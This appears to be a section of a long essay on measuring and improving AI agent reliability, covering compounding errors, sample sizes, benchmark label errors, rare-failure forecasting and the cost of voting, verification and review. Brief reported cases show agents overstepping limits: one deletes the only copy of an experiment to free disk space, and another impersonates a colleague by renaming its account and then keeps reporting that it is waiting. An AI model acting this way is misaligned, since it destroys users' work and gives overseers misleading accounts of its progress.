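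Actual repair rates vary widely. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents that repaired software, carried out tasks in a computer terminal or analyzed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake, but the rate was 72% for software repair and 19% for terminal tasks. In the formula, those rates would raise 69 steps to 247 for software repair and 85 for terminal tasks.

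The researchers attribute the difference to feedback. Agents repairing software often overlooked their mistakes, but a failing test revealed the problem and a passing test confirmed the repair. In the terminal, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to confirm a fix. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught their own mistake only about one time in seven. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback, but *ASIWorld* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated survival game. Most agents eventually got past explicit errors but lost track of details when no error message prompted them.

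Agents often have evidence of a mistake even without an error message. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the study included only failures, it can't show how often agents act on such evidence and succeed. But it suggests that agents could have repaired many fatal mistakes with information they already had.

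A recovered run can still cause harm. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it passes the final check, but one agent that passed had run out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room.

### Mistakes that come together

Multiplying per-step success rates is also misleading when mistakes cluster. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

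Suppose for simplicity that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. The table applies this model using the average run length in each domain and compares the results with those for independent mistakes at the same overall rate.

| | Software repair (28 steps) | Terminal tasks (33 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that are wrong | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Runs without a mistake, if mistakes are independent | 25% | 2% |
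| Runs without a mistake, if they cluster | 43% | 17% |

When errors cluster, the same number of wrong steps falls in fewer runs, so more runs are perfect than if errors were independent. Raising the average per-step accuracy to the power n, the number of steps, therefore underestimates how many runs are perfect. It also doesn't show how badly the other runs go.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that one mistake causes the next. This is probably part of the explanation, given what Sinha and colleagues found when they planted errors in a model's history. But a weak model or a hard task would also produce many mistakes close together, even if none caused another, and pooled data from thousands of runs can't distinguish these explanations. The annotators also found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs, so not every failure starts with one decisive error.

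### Steps that do not matter

The formula also assumes that an error at any step ruins the task. If a task has 1,000 steps but only errors at 20 of them would ruin it, an agent with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 82% of the time. Multiplying over all 1,000 steps gives 0.004%.

The outcome of a long task can depend on only a few steps. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of the run's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Greater accuracy while waiting would have helped only if the agent had used a turn to check whom it had asked.

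Across the 95 failed runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. This doesn't by itself show that faults become less likely as a task goes on. Annotators had to mark the earliest fault that led to the failure, and a run that continues long after that fault makes it look earlier as a percentage of the run.

The error rate per step also varies by domain, so a rate measured in one domain is a poor guide to the rate in another. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that agents acting in a physical or simulated space can break down after a few actions, while agents browsing the web can remain robust over a similar number.

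Even within one domain, the number of steps an agent takes is partly a result of its mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A chart of success against the steps agents took would make long tasks look harder than they are, because mistakes lengthened some of the failed runs. METR avoids this particular error by measuring a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it, which doesn't change when the agent gets stuck.

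## Why the last errors are hard to measure

Cutting an agent's error rate per step from 0.1% to 0.01% lets it handle tasks ten times as long, but a 100-step test would usually show no errors at either rate. If steps are independent, an agent with 99.9% accuracy per step completes 100 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, and one with 99.99% accuracy does so about 99% of the time. Finding rare failures therefore takes a lot of testing. As real failures become rarer, mistakes in the test itself also make up a larger share of the failures it records.

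### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on f is the value that makes this chance 5%. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. At this confidence level, it takes about 300 trials without a failure to show 99% reliability, 3,000 to show 99.9%, and 30,000 to show 99.99%.

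A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so showing 99.9% reliability then takes 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. A system that just meets the standard, with a true failure rate of 0.1%, has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to show 99.9% reliability with a failure-free run therefore needs a system that is close to 99.99% reliable.

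Comparing two models takes even more trials. The usual formula for the number per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

where f₁ and f₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials needed per model |
|---|---|
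| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 4,700 |
| 99.9% and 99.95% | 47,000 |

In every row the better model fails half as often, but detecting that improvement takes about ten times as many tasks with each extra nine of reliability. Giving both models the same tasks can reduce the number needed. If the better model failed only on tasks that the worse one also failed, about 1,600 shared tasks would be enough to distinguish a 99% success rate from 99.5%.

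All these figures assume that each trial is an independent sample of the work the system will do. Running 30 tasks 100 times each also makes 3,000 trials, but if an agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the repeat runs add no information. Passing all 30 tasks would then show only that the agent fails on less than about 10% of tasks. Similarly, an agent that passed all 26 sound airline tasks in τ-bench could still have a failure rate of 11%.

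### How far a driverless car would have to drive

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to driverless cars. In *Driving to safety*, written for the American research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles of test driving it would take to show that such cars are reliable, using human drivers as the standard. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, which is almost eight nines of reliability per mile. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

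A clean record is the cheapest kind of proof, and Kalra and Paddock also worked out what it would take if some failures occurred.

| What the test should show | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human one, with no failures in testing | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million |

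The second row requires about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the count. If the cars were 5% safer than people instead of 20%, proving it would take 215 billion miles. The human death rate used for comparison also changes during the test. American drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 rate.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish in advance that self-driving cars are safe enough, and they recommend adding simulations, pilot programs and rules that change as evidence arrives. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so measuring the injury rate takes about a seventieth of the miles. A developer can learn a good deal from that rate if cars that cause fewer injuries also cause fewer deaths.

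Testers can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, but they have difficulty finding thousands of different tasks that resemble real use and have correct answers.

### Faulty airline tasks

A label error is a test item whose official answer or automatic check is wrong. Suppose 5% of a test's items reject every correct answer. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% on the sound items makes a tenth as many errors on them. But its overall score rises only from 94.1% to 94.9%, so on a chart of test scores it seems to have reached a plateau.

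The problem was much larger in τ-bench. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found 24 of its 50 airline tasks faulty, so Rabanser and colleagues left them out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues separately audited the tasks and found 25 faulty (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026). Nine had problems with the airline's policy, such as an official answer that broke it. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

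*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes such an error in τ²-bench, a later version of the test. A customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 and answers $708. The automatic check marks this answer wrong because it isn't $1,628, a figure that includes the flights the customer had just asked to cancel.

When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that 13 models passed on all five attempts (pass^5) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that the faulty tasks caused about 62% of the original failures on this measure. The models still failed at least once on 60% of the sound tasks, so most of the apparent unreliability on those tasks was real.

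The auditors looked first at tasks that nearly every agent failed and at tasks where more capable agents did worse. This is a sensible way to find faulty tasks, but removing sound tasks just because they are hard would also raise the scores, so they checked the flagged tasks by hand.

Faulty tasks distort some measures of reliability more than others. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' calibration improved most between the full airline test and the clean one, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, perhaps partly because agents fail an impossible task on every run, which counts as perfect consistency.

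Grading errors can also make a system look better than it is. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a method for generating verifiers, identifies two dozen airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution changes nothing in the database. On these tasks, the generated verifier could not distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing. People eventually notice a false failure when every good model hits it, but few investigate a false pass.

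### The slowdown on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real faults in open-source software, and developers widely used it to report progress in programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

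Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instructions. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the instructions. The remaining seven had other problems. Three experts had already reviewed each task to remove such faults when the benchmark was built.

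The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the test, so they could account for much of the slowdown. As the best score rose, the number of failed tasks fell by 24%, from about 125 to 95. If the best models failed all 82 faulty tasks at both dates, their failures on the remaining tasks fell by 70%, from about 43 to 13.

But models did not fail all of them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If those 31 were among the 82 and the best models solved them at both dates, failures on the other tasks fell from about 74 to 44, or 40%. In both calculations, models improved faster than their scores indicated, and the test flaws found in the audit did not explain all the remaining failures.

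GPT-5.2's success on nearly impossible tasks suggests contamination, meaning that it saw test material during training. In its written reasoning on one such task, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the instructions did not, and correctly named the software version that introduced it. All the leading models OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions. Contamination raises scores, so it could have hidden a real slowdown even as the faulty tasks made progress look slower than it was.

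In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The research group Epoch AI also labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### What remained after cleaning

Older tests often become saturated, meaning the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Researchers have tended to blame the remaining failures on label errors and move on to harder tests. Audits of several saturated tests found that label errors explained some of these failures but not all.

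MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was for years a standard measure of a model's knowledge. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject and estimated that 6.49% of all the test's questions were faulty. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had errors. Some had the wrong official answer, and others were unclear or had more than one right answer.

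Counting only the error-free virology questions moved Llama 3.1 405B from eighth to joint first among ten leading models. Excluding the flawed questions removed one source of error, but the 43 that remained were too few to rank the models. The published scores correspond to 40 correct answers for the four joint leaders and 39 for the next three models, so one question separated first place from fifth.

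Gema and colleagues also found that, in law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. They suspect that the models had memorized the official answers. A high score on a faulty test can therefore be a sign of memorization.

The most direct evidence on residual error comes from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* by Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025). To clean samples from fifteen older tests, they gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key, removed badly written questions, and then tested 24 models on the remaining questions. The table shows three of the fifteen tests.

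| Test | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Share of errors the test caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, simple arithmetic problems | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd, working out what a pronoun refers to | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The share of errors that came from the test itself ranged from zero to 93%, and was more than half on most of the tests. Because the share varies so much, readers can't apply a standard correction to an unaudited score.

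The real errors were sometimes systematic. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus, correctly got 737, then rounded up to 738, explaining that a school can't hire a fraction of a bus. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. Three other models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time. Anyone who dismissed the last 5% of failures as noise would have missed these patterns.

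OpenAI's o1 had the lowest average error rate, 0.75%, and made no mistakes on ten of the fifteen cleaned tests. But even its perfect score on 273 SVAMP questions is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.1%. Newer models would probably do better, but the cleaned tests are too small to show how much, since none has more than 274 questions.

Image recognition went through the same stage earlier. By 2022 the best models scored above 96% on a version of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, that accepts more than one right answer per picture. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes of one such model. Five reviewers debated the difficult cases, such as whether unbaked bagels count as dough. They settled whether a yellow car was a taxi by identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up that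 city's taxis.

The reviewers decided that 298 of the 676 answers marked wrong were not clear mistakes, which raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%, a gain of about a quarter of a nine. About 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes were major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who understood the categories. The reviewers had checked only answers marked wrong, so their corrections could hardly lower the score, and any wrong answers that had been marked right stayed hidden.

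### Why METR stops at 80%

METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success but not at 99%, partly because rare failures are hard to measure. A 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short. METR finds it harder to design short tasks and to measure how long people take on them. The result would also depend much more on choices of method and on any broken tasks.

By the rule of three, showing 99% success at a single task length would take about 300 different tasks of that length with no failures. METR's set has about 230 tasks of all lengths. A fitted curve can combine evidence from different lengths, but then the estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape. A few broken tasks would also matter far more than they do when measuring 50% success. If 1% of the short tasks were impossible, a perfect model would score 99% on them.

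METR expects the true horizon at higher success rates to show a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown similarly. This is a reasonable default, but the evidence is limited because both horizons come from the same fitted curve and neither gives much information about failures that occur once in a hundred short tasks. For the assumption to hold, models must reduce their rare failures on easy tasks as quickly as they learn to do harder ones.

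Even if the trends match, a forecaster would still need to know today's 99% horizon, and the twentyfold gap that Ord reported between two curves equals more than four doublings. METR has also warned since May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### Predicting failures before they happen

Testing only whether a failure occurs discards information about how likely it was. If one request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad answer and another has a 1 in a billion chance, a single attempt at each will almost certainly look fine. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured these chances directly in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and used them to predict failures in much larger samples.

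For each query, researchers calculated the probability p that the model would produce a particular harmful output. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so they could usually compute p for a given text without waiting for the model to write it. They converted p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.

The method relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assumed one called the Gumbel, for which the highest scores form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. In terms of the original probabilities, the line means

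−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where Q(n) is roughly the failure probability of the riskiest query among n, and the fit supplies c and k. In this invented example, the first two rows determine the rest.

| Number of queries | Riskiest query's chance of producing the failure |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

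No failure is likely in the first thousand queries, but the trend among the near misses predicts trouble at a hundred thousand.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Someone deciding whether to release a model would worry most about forecasts that are too low.

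The forecasts were still off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 250 for the simpler method. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that landed within a factor of ten, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method was better at predicting how common high-risk queries would be, with an average error of a factor of six or seven.

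The method also worked on a less artificial measure. The researchers sampled many full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how often they contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. This required at least 100 answers per query, which offsets much of the benefit of using fewer queries.

Each forecast fits a line to only ten scores, so another sample of queries can give a different line, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line begins. The researchers never extended a forecast by more than a factor of 1,000, whereas a popular model answers billions of queries. They also drew the small and large samples from the same source, but real users change what they ask, and people trying to misuse a model adapt to its defenses.

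Jones and colleagues studied harmful behavior rather than ordinary mistakes, but the same approach could in principle estimate how often an agent mishandles a refund. It would work best for erratic failures, because even a one-in-a-thousand failure rate on a task can be measured. It would miss consistent failures on kinds of requests that the sample didn't include. The test would also need exceptionally accurate answer keys. An agent appears to fail a task with a wrong answer key every time, so the tasks with the ten highest failure rates could easily all be mislabeled.

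## What it costs to buy more reliability

Users can pay to reduce a model's mistakes by running it several times, checking its output, sending doubtful cases to a person or switching to a more expensive model. The price of each extra nine of reliability depends largely on whether the errors vary randomly between runs or recur every time, and the number of nines worth buying depends on how much a mistake costs.

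### Voting

In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and the system keeps the most common answer. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and there is only one possible wrong answer. A majority vote over three attempts then fails if two or three are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time.

The last column of the table describes a model with the same 10% average error rate, but half of its errors come from the 5% of tasks that it fails every time. The other half occur at random across the remaining tasks.

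| Votes | Error if all errors are random | Error if half are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.0% |

When all errors are random, every four extra votes add about one nine of reliability, so Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work holds almost exactly. When half the errors recur on every attempt, three votes remove most of the errors that voting can remove, and no number of votes gets the error rate below 5%. Real models seem closer to the second case, since *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* reports that language model failures follow strong systematic patterns.

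Voting can also reduce accuracy. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right only 40% of the time, the majority of three votes is right 35% of the time. And voting requires answers that a program can compare, so it works much better for a number or a category than for a letter to a customer.

### Retrying until a check passes

Using a verifier can take much less compute than voting. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its verifier passes every good output and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier passes 900 good outputs and 10 bad ones, so 1.1% of accepted outputs are wrong. If the system retries after every rejection, it needs only 1.1 attempts per task on average, plus the checks. Voting over five attempts gives a similar error rate but takes more than four times as many attempts per task.

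A verifier that is somewhat too strict does little harm. If it also rejected one good output in ten, the error rate would be 1.2% and the average task would take 1.2 attempts. Adding another nine of reliability, however, would require a verifier that passes only 1% of bad outputs.

Fixed failures are dangerous here because a system that retries until an output passes will keep producing wrong outputs until the verifier accepts one by mistake. On a task that the model always fails, this verifier has a 65% chance of accepting a wrong output within ten attempts. For the half-fixed model in the table, unlimited retries would leave an error rate of about 5.5%. Passing the task to a person after three rejected attempts would cut that to 1.9%, and the person would receive fewer than 4% of the tasks.

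Good verifiers are hard to find for work that a program can't check. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of agents on office-style tasks, used fixed rules to detect forbidden actions, such as emailing someone the task never authorized. A language model that read only the transcripts missed 37 of the 96 violations. In a smaller comparison, the judging model also received the complete service logs. It still missed the same 12 of 27 violations and raised two false alarms. It had the evidence but did not apply the rule reliably over a long record.

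A verifier that missed ordinary mistakes at that rate would reduce a 10% error rate only to 4.1%. But language models can judge other things better. *Claw-Eval*'s judges gave the same score as people 95% of the time on a random sample of items that called for judgment, such as response quality.

A model may make its answers worse by checking its own work. *Trust as a Trajectory Property* (Yu, 2026) reports that self-critique lowered accuracy from 88% to 56%, while critique by a different model raised it to 90%. In the same experiments with real models, the benefit of repeated checking peaked after two rounds. This fits the arithmetic above, since a second check by the same model tends to miss the same errors.

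### Declining the hard cases

Abstention raises reliability by answering fewer cases. Imagine 1,000 tasks that a model sorts by how confident it is:

| Model's confidence | Tasks | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 7 |
| Medium | 200 | 30 |
| Low | 100 | 63 |

The model's error rate is 10% if it answers everything, 4.1% if it declines the low-confidence tasks, and 1% if it answers only the high-confidence ones. The last policy raises reliability from 90% to 99% without any improvement in the model, but it leaves 300 tasks for somebody else to do, and the model would have got 207 of them right.

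The gain depends entirely on how well the model's confidence separates the tasks it gets right from the ones it gets wrong. If confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, declining 300 tasks would leave the error rate on the rest at 10%. Rabanser and colleagues' GAIA results showed that a buyer can't assume this separation improves with accuracy.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much reliability can be bought. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that got about 0.22% of moves wrong, so on its own it would usually fail within the first thousand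 moves.

Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

1. Each call to the model makes a single move. The model receives the rules, the overall strategy and the current position, and returns a move and the new position.
2. The system discards answers that are very long or badly formatted.
3. It keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other, then goes on to the next move.

If a call is right with probability p and there is only one wrong rival, the vote picks the right move with probability

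1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power s gives the chance of completing s moves without an error. The table applies the formula to GPT-4.1 mini.

| Lead required (k) | Error per move | Chance of completing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.000001% | 98.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error by about 450, which adds more than two and a half nines of reliability. The team required a lead of three votes, and the system solved the puzzle perfectly.

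The expected cost is about

c × s × k / (2p − 1)

where c is the cost of one call. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total cost grows as s × ln s. A puzzle ten times as long would cost roughly 14% more per move.

The same formula shows why the cheapest model can be a bad buy. Meyerson and colleagues projected the cost of a 95% chance of success with different models.

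| Model | Error per move | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |

GPT-4.1 nano costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-4.1 mini, but it would need about 100 calls per move instead of three. o3-mini makes slightly fewer mistakes than GPT-4.1 mini, but not few enough to reduce the number of votes, so its higher price brings no benefit. The cheapest option was gpt-oss-20B, but the team chose GPT-4.1 mini because they found OpenAI's service more dependable than the one hosting gpt-oss-20B.

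Splitting the work into single moves is essential. If each call made 1,000 moves, two calls would rarely produce the same sequence, and the formula gives a cost about six times higher. At 5,000 moves per call, it would be about 40,000 times higher.

The method suits this puzzle unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each move depends only on the current position, and a program can tell whether two answers match. The correct moves are also known in advance, which let the team measure p before paying for the full run. Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, describes it in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as executing a known plan and leaves planning and idea generation to future work. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this but say they wanted to test execution over many steps.

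Even here, the errors were not fully independent. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding odd-looking answers helped, because the error rate rose to about 10% for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens. If the model had usually gotten even one move wrong, voting would have failed on that move and ruined the whole run. Most long office tasks probably include several steps that the model usually gets wrong.

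### What checking layers do to ordinary records

In November 2026, InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reported a much less encouraging result from testing six layers of checking on a more ordinary job, extracting records with a language model. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records, which is a form of abstention. The remaining records looked better because the bad ones were gone, but neither method recovered accuracy.

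InfoQ therefore recommends tracking yield as well as accuracy. Yield can be defined as the share of all cases that the system gets right. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, answering only the high-confidence ones raises accuracy from 90% to 99% but lowers yield from 90% to 69.3%. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure would think the system had improved, but staff would have to handle the 300 withheld tasks.

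The initial extraction limited the yield of the whole system, which makes sense because a later check can reject a misread invoice number but usually can't supply the right one. The two experiments are consistent if most of the extraction errors would recur on every attempt and most of MAKER's were random, although the InfoQ test and the puzzle differ in many other ways.

Deterministic checks, such as table lookups, did better than paid models in the InfoQ test. When a job repeats exactly, a developer can also remove the model from most runs. *Good to Go* (2026) describes a system that records an agent doing a periodic task once, then replays the same steps. According to its title, the system achieves 99% success with 99% fewer tokens. A replay repeats any mistakes in the recording, but a person has to check the recording only once.

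### Longer reasoning and more expensive models

Larger reasoning budgets have uneven effects on reliability. *Claw-Eval* ran two models on 161 tasks at low and high reasoning budgets and measured pass^3. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32.3% to 55.9% while writing 2.6 times as much text. GPT-5.4 wrote 2.3 times as much and gained 2.4 points, from 57.8% to 60.2%. It scored slightly higher at the medium budget than at the high one, so the increase from medium to high doesn't seem to have helped.

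*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) examines the same problem for long tasks. Ord used a METR chart showing how each model's 50% time horizon grew as METR let it spend more, and divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost. The human engineers in the data cost about $120 an hour. The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their most economical point, but their hourly cost rose steeply as they approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour.

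Ord calls a model saturated once a 10% increase in spending adds only 1% to its horizon. At that rate, doubling the horizon takes about 1,000 times as much money. Under his constant-hazard model, raising success on a task from 50% to 90% requires a horizon 6.6 times as long. At the saturation rate, that would take more than 100 million times the spending, so a buyer at that point needs a better model or a verifier.

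These hourly figures are probably too high. As Ord acknowledges, METR didn't have final prices for the OpenAI models, so it estimated them from those of an older, expensive model. He also divides the budget allowed for any task by the length of a typical task. A large budget raises the horizon partly by paying for a few very long tasks, so the average task near the horizon may cost much less than the full budget. The diminishing returns within each model are better supported than his suggestion that each generation of agents costs more per hour than the last.

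Across models, higher spending also doesn't reliably bring better results. *InfraBench* (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 12 jobs that involved repairing or setting up computer systems, with three attempts at each job. The last column below shows the total cost divided by the number of perfect attempts.

| Model | Total cost | Perfect attempts, out of 36 | Cost per perfect attempt |
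|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $57.82 | 28 | $2.07 |
| Grok 4.5 | $15.47 | 27 | $0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $193.93 | 23 | $8.43 |
| MiMo V2.5 | $0.82 | 14 | $0.06 |

Fable 5 cost $42 more than Grok 4.5 and completed one more attempt perfectly, a difference that could easily be luck. Fable 5 earned at least half marks on 91.7% of attempts, compared with 86.1% for Grok 4.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most expensive because it used so many tokens. It took 1,630 steps on one job, and *InfraBench* warns that long runs can reflect repeated failure. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports that failed runs can cost as much as successful ones.

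MiMo V2.5 is by far the best value in the last column, but that column assigns no cost to failures. This is reasonable only if the buyer can recognize and discard a failure at no cost. Otherwise, the 22 imperfect attempts could cost far more than the $0.82 spent on the model.

Simple failure rates can also leave out the work of repairing outputs. Fronset's *A Near-Zero LLM Failure Rate Can Still Hide a Heavy Repair Load* reports that MiniMax M2.5 failed outright on 0.4% of more than 40,000 calls, but another 34.3% of its outputs needed repair before use. Fronset sells model comparisons and doesn't explain the result, so it is best taken as one example of what to measure.

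### When a mistake costs more than the task

Suppose a model costs $0.50 a task, a person costs $20, and the person makes no mistakes. If nobody checks the model's work, automation saves money when

0.50 + (error rate × cost of a mistake) < 20

| Cost of a mistake | Highest error rate at which unchecked automation pays | Nines needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 9.75% | 1.0 |
| $5,000 | 0.39% | 2.4 |
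| $100,000 | 0.02% | 3.7 |

Every tenfold increase in the cost of a mistake adds one nine to the reliability required. The model's price barely changes that requirement. If the model were free, the highest acceptable error rate when a mistake costs $5,000 would rise only from 0.39% to 0.4%. Lower token prices therefore do little for such a job unless the owner spends the savings on more votes, checks or reasoning.

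People make mistakes too, which lowers the standard the model has to meet. If the person got 1% of these tasks wrong, each task would cost $20 plus an expected $50 in damage, and the model would be cheaper if its error rate were below 1.39%. To make this comparison, employers need to know the human error rate, which many have never measured.

The formula also uses the same cost for every mistake. If one mistake in a hundred costs $500,000 and the rest cost nothing, the average is still $5,000, but the $500,000 mistake might bankrupt a small company. *Claw-Eval* deals with this by scoring an attempt as zero if the agent takes any forbidden action, however well it did the rest of the task.

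### Paying people to look for rare errors

Suppose a reviewer charges $5 to check each task and catches 80% of the errors, and a person redoes each task that fails the check for $20. The cheapest arrangement depends on how often the model makes a mistake.

| Cost of a mistake | Use the model unchecked | Review every task | Have a person do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Below 3.5% | 3.5% to 26% | Above 26% |
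| $5,000 | Below 0.13% | 0.13% to 1.4% | Above 1.4% |

Review lets automation save money at much higher error rates. When a mistake costs $5,000, review raises the highest acceptable error rate from 0.39% to 1.4%. But review costs ten times as much as the model, so the savings are much smaller than the model's price alone suggests.

As the model improves, reviewers must check more outputs to find each error, so each one costs more to catch. At a 10% error rate, catching one error costs $62.50 in review time. At 1% it costs $625, and at 0.1% it costs $6,250. That is more than the $5,000 a mistake costs, so the owner of a 99.9% reliable system may rationally stop checking it.

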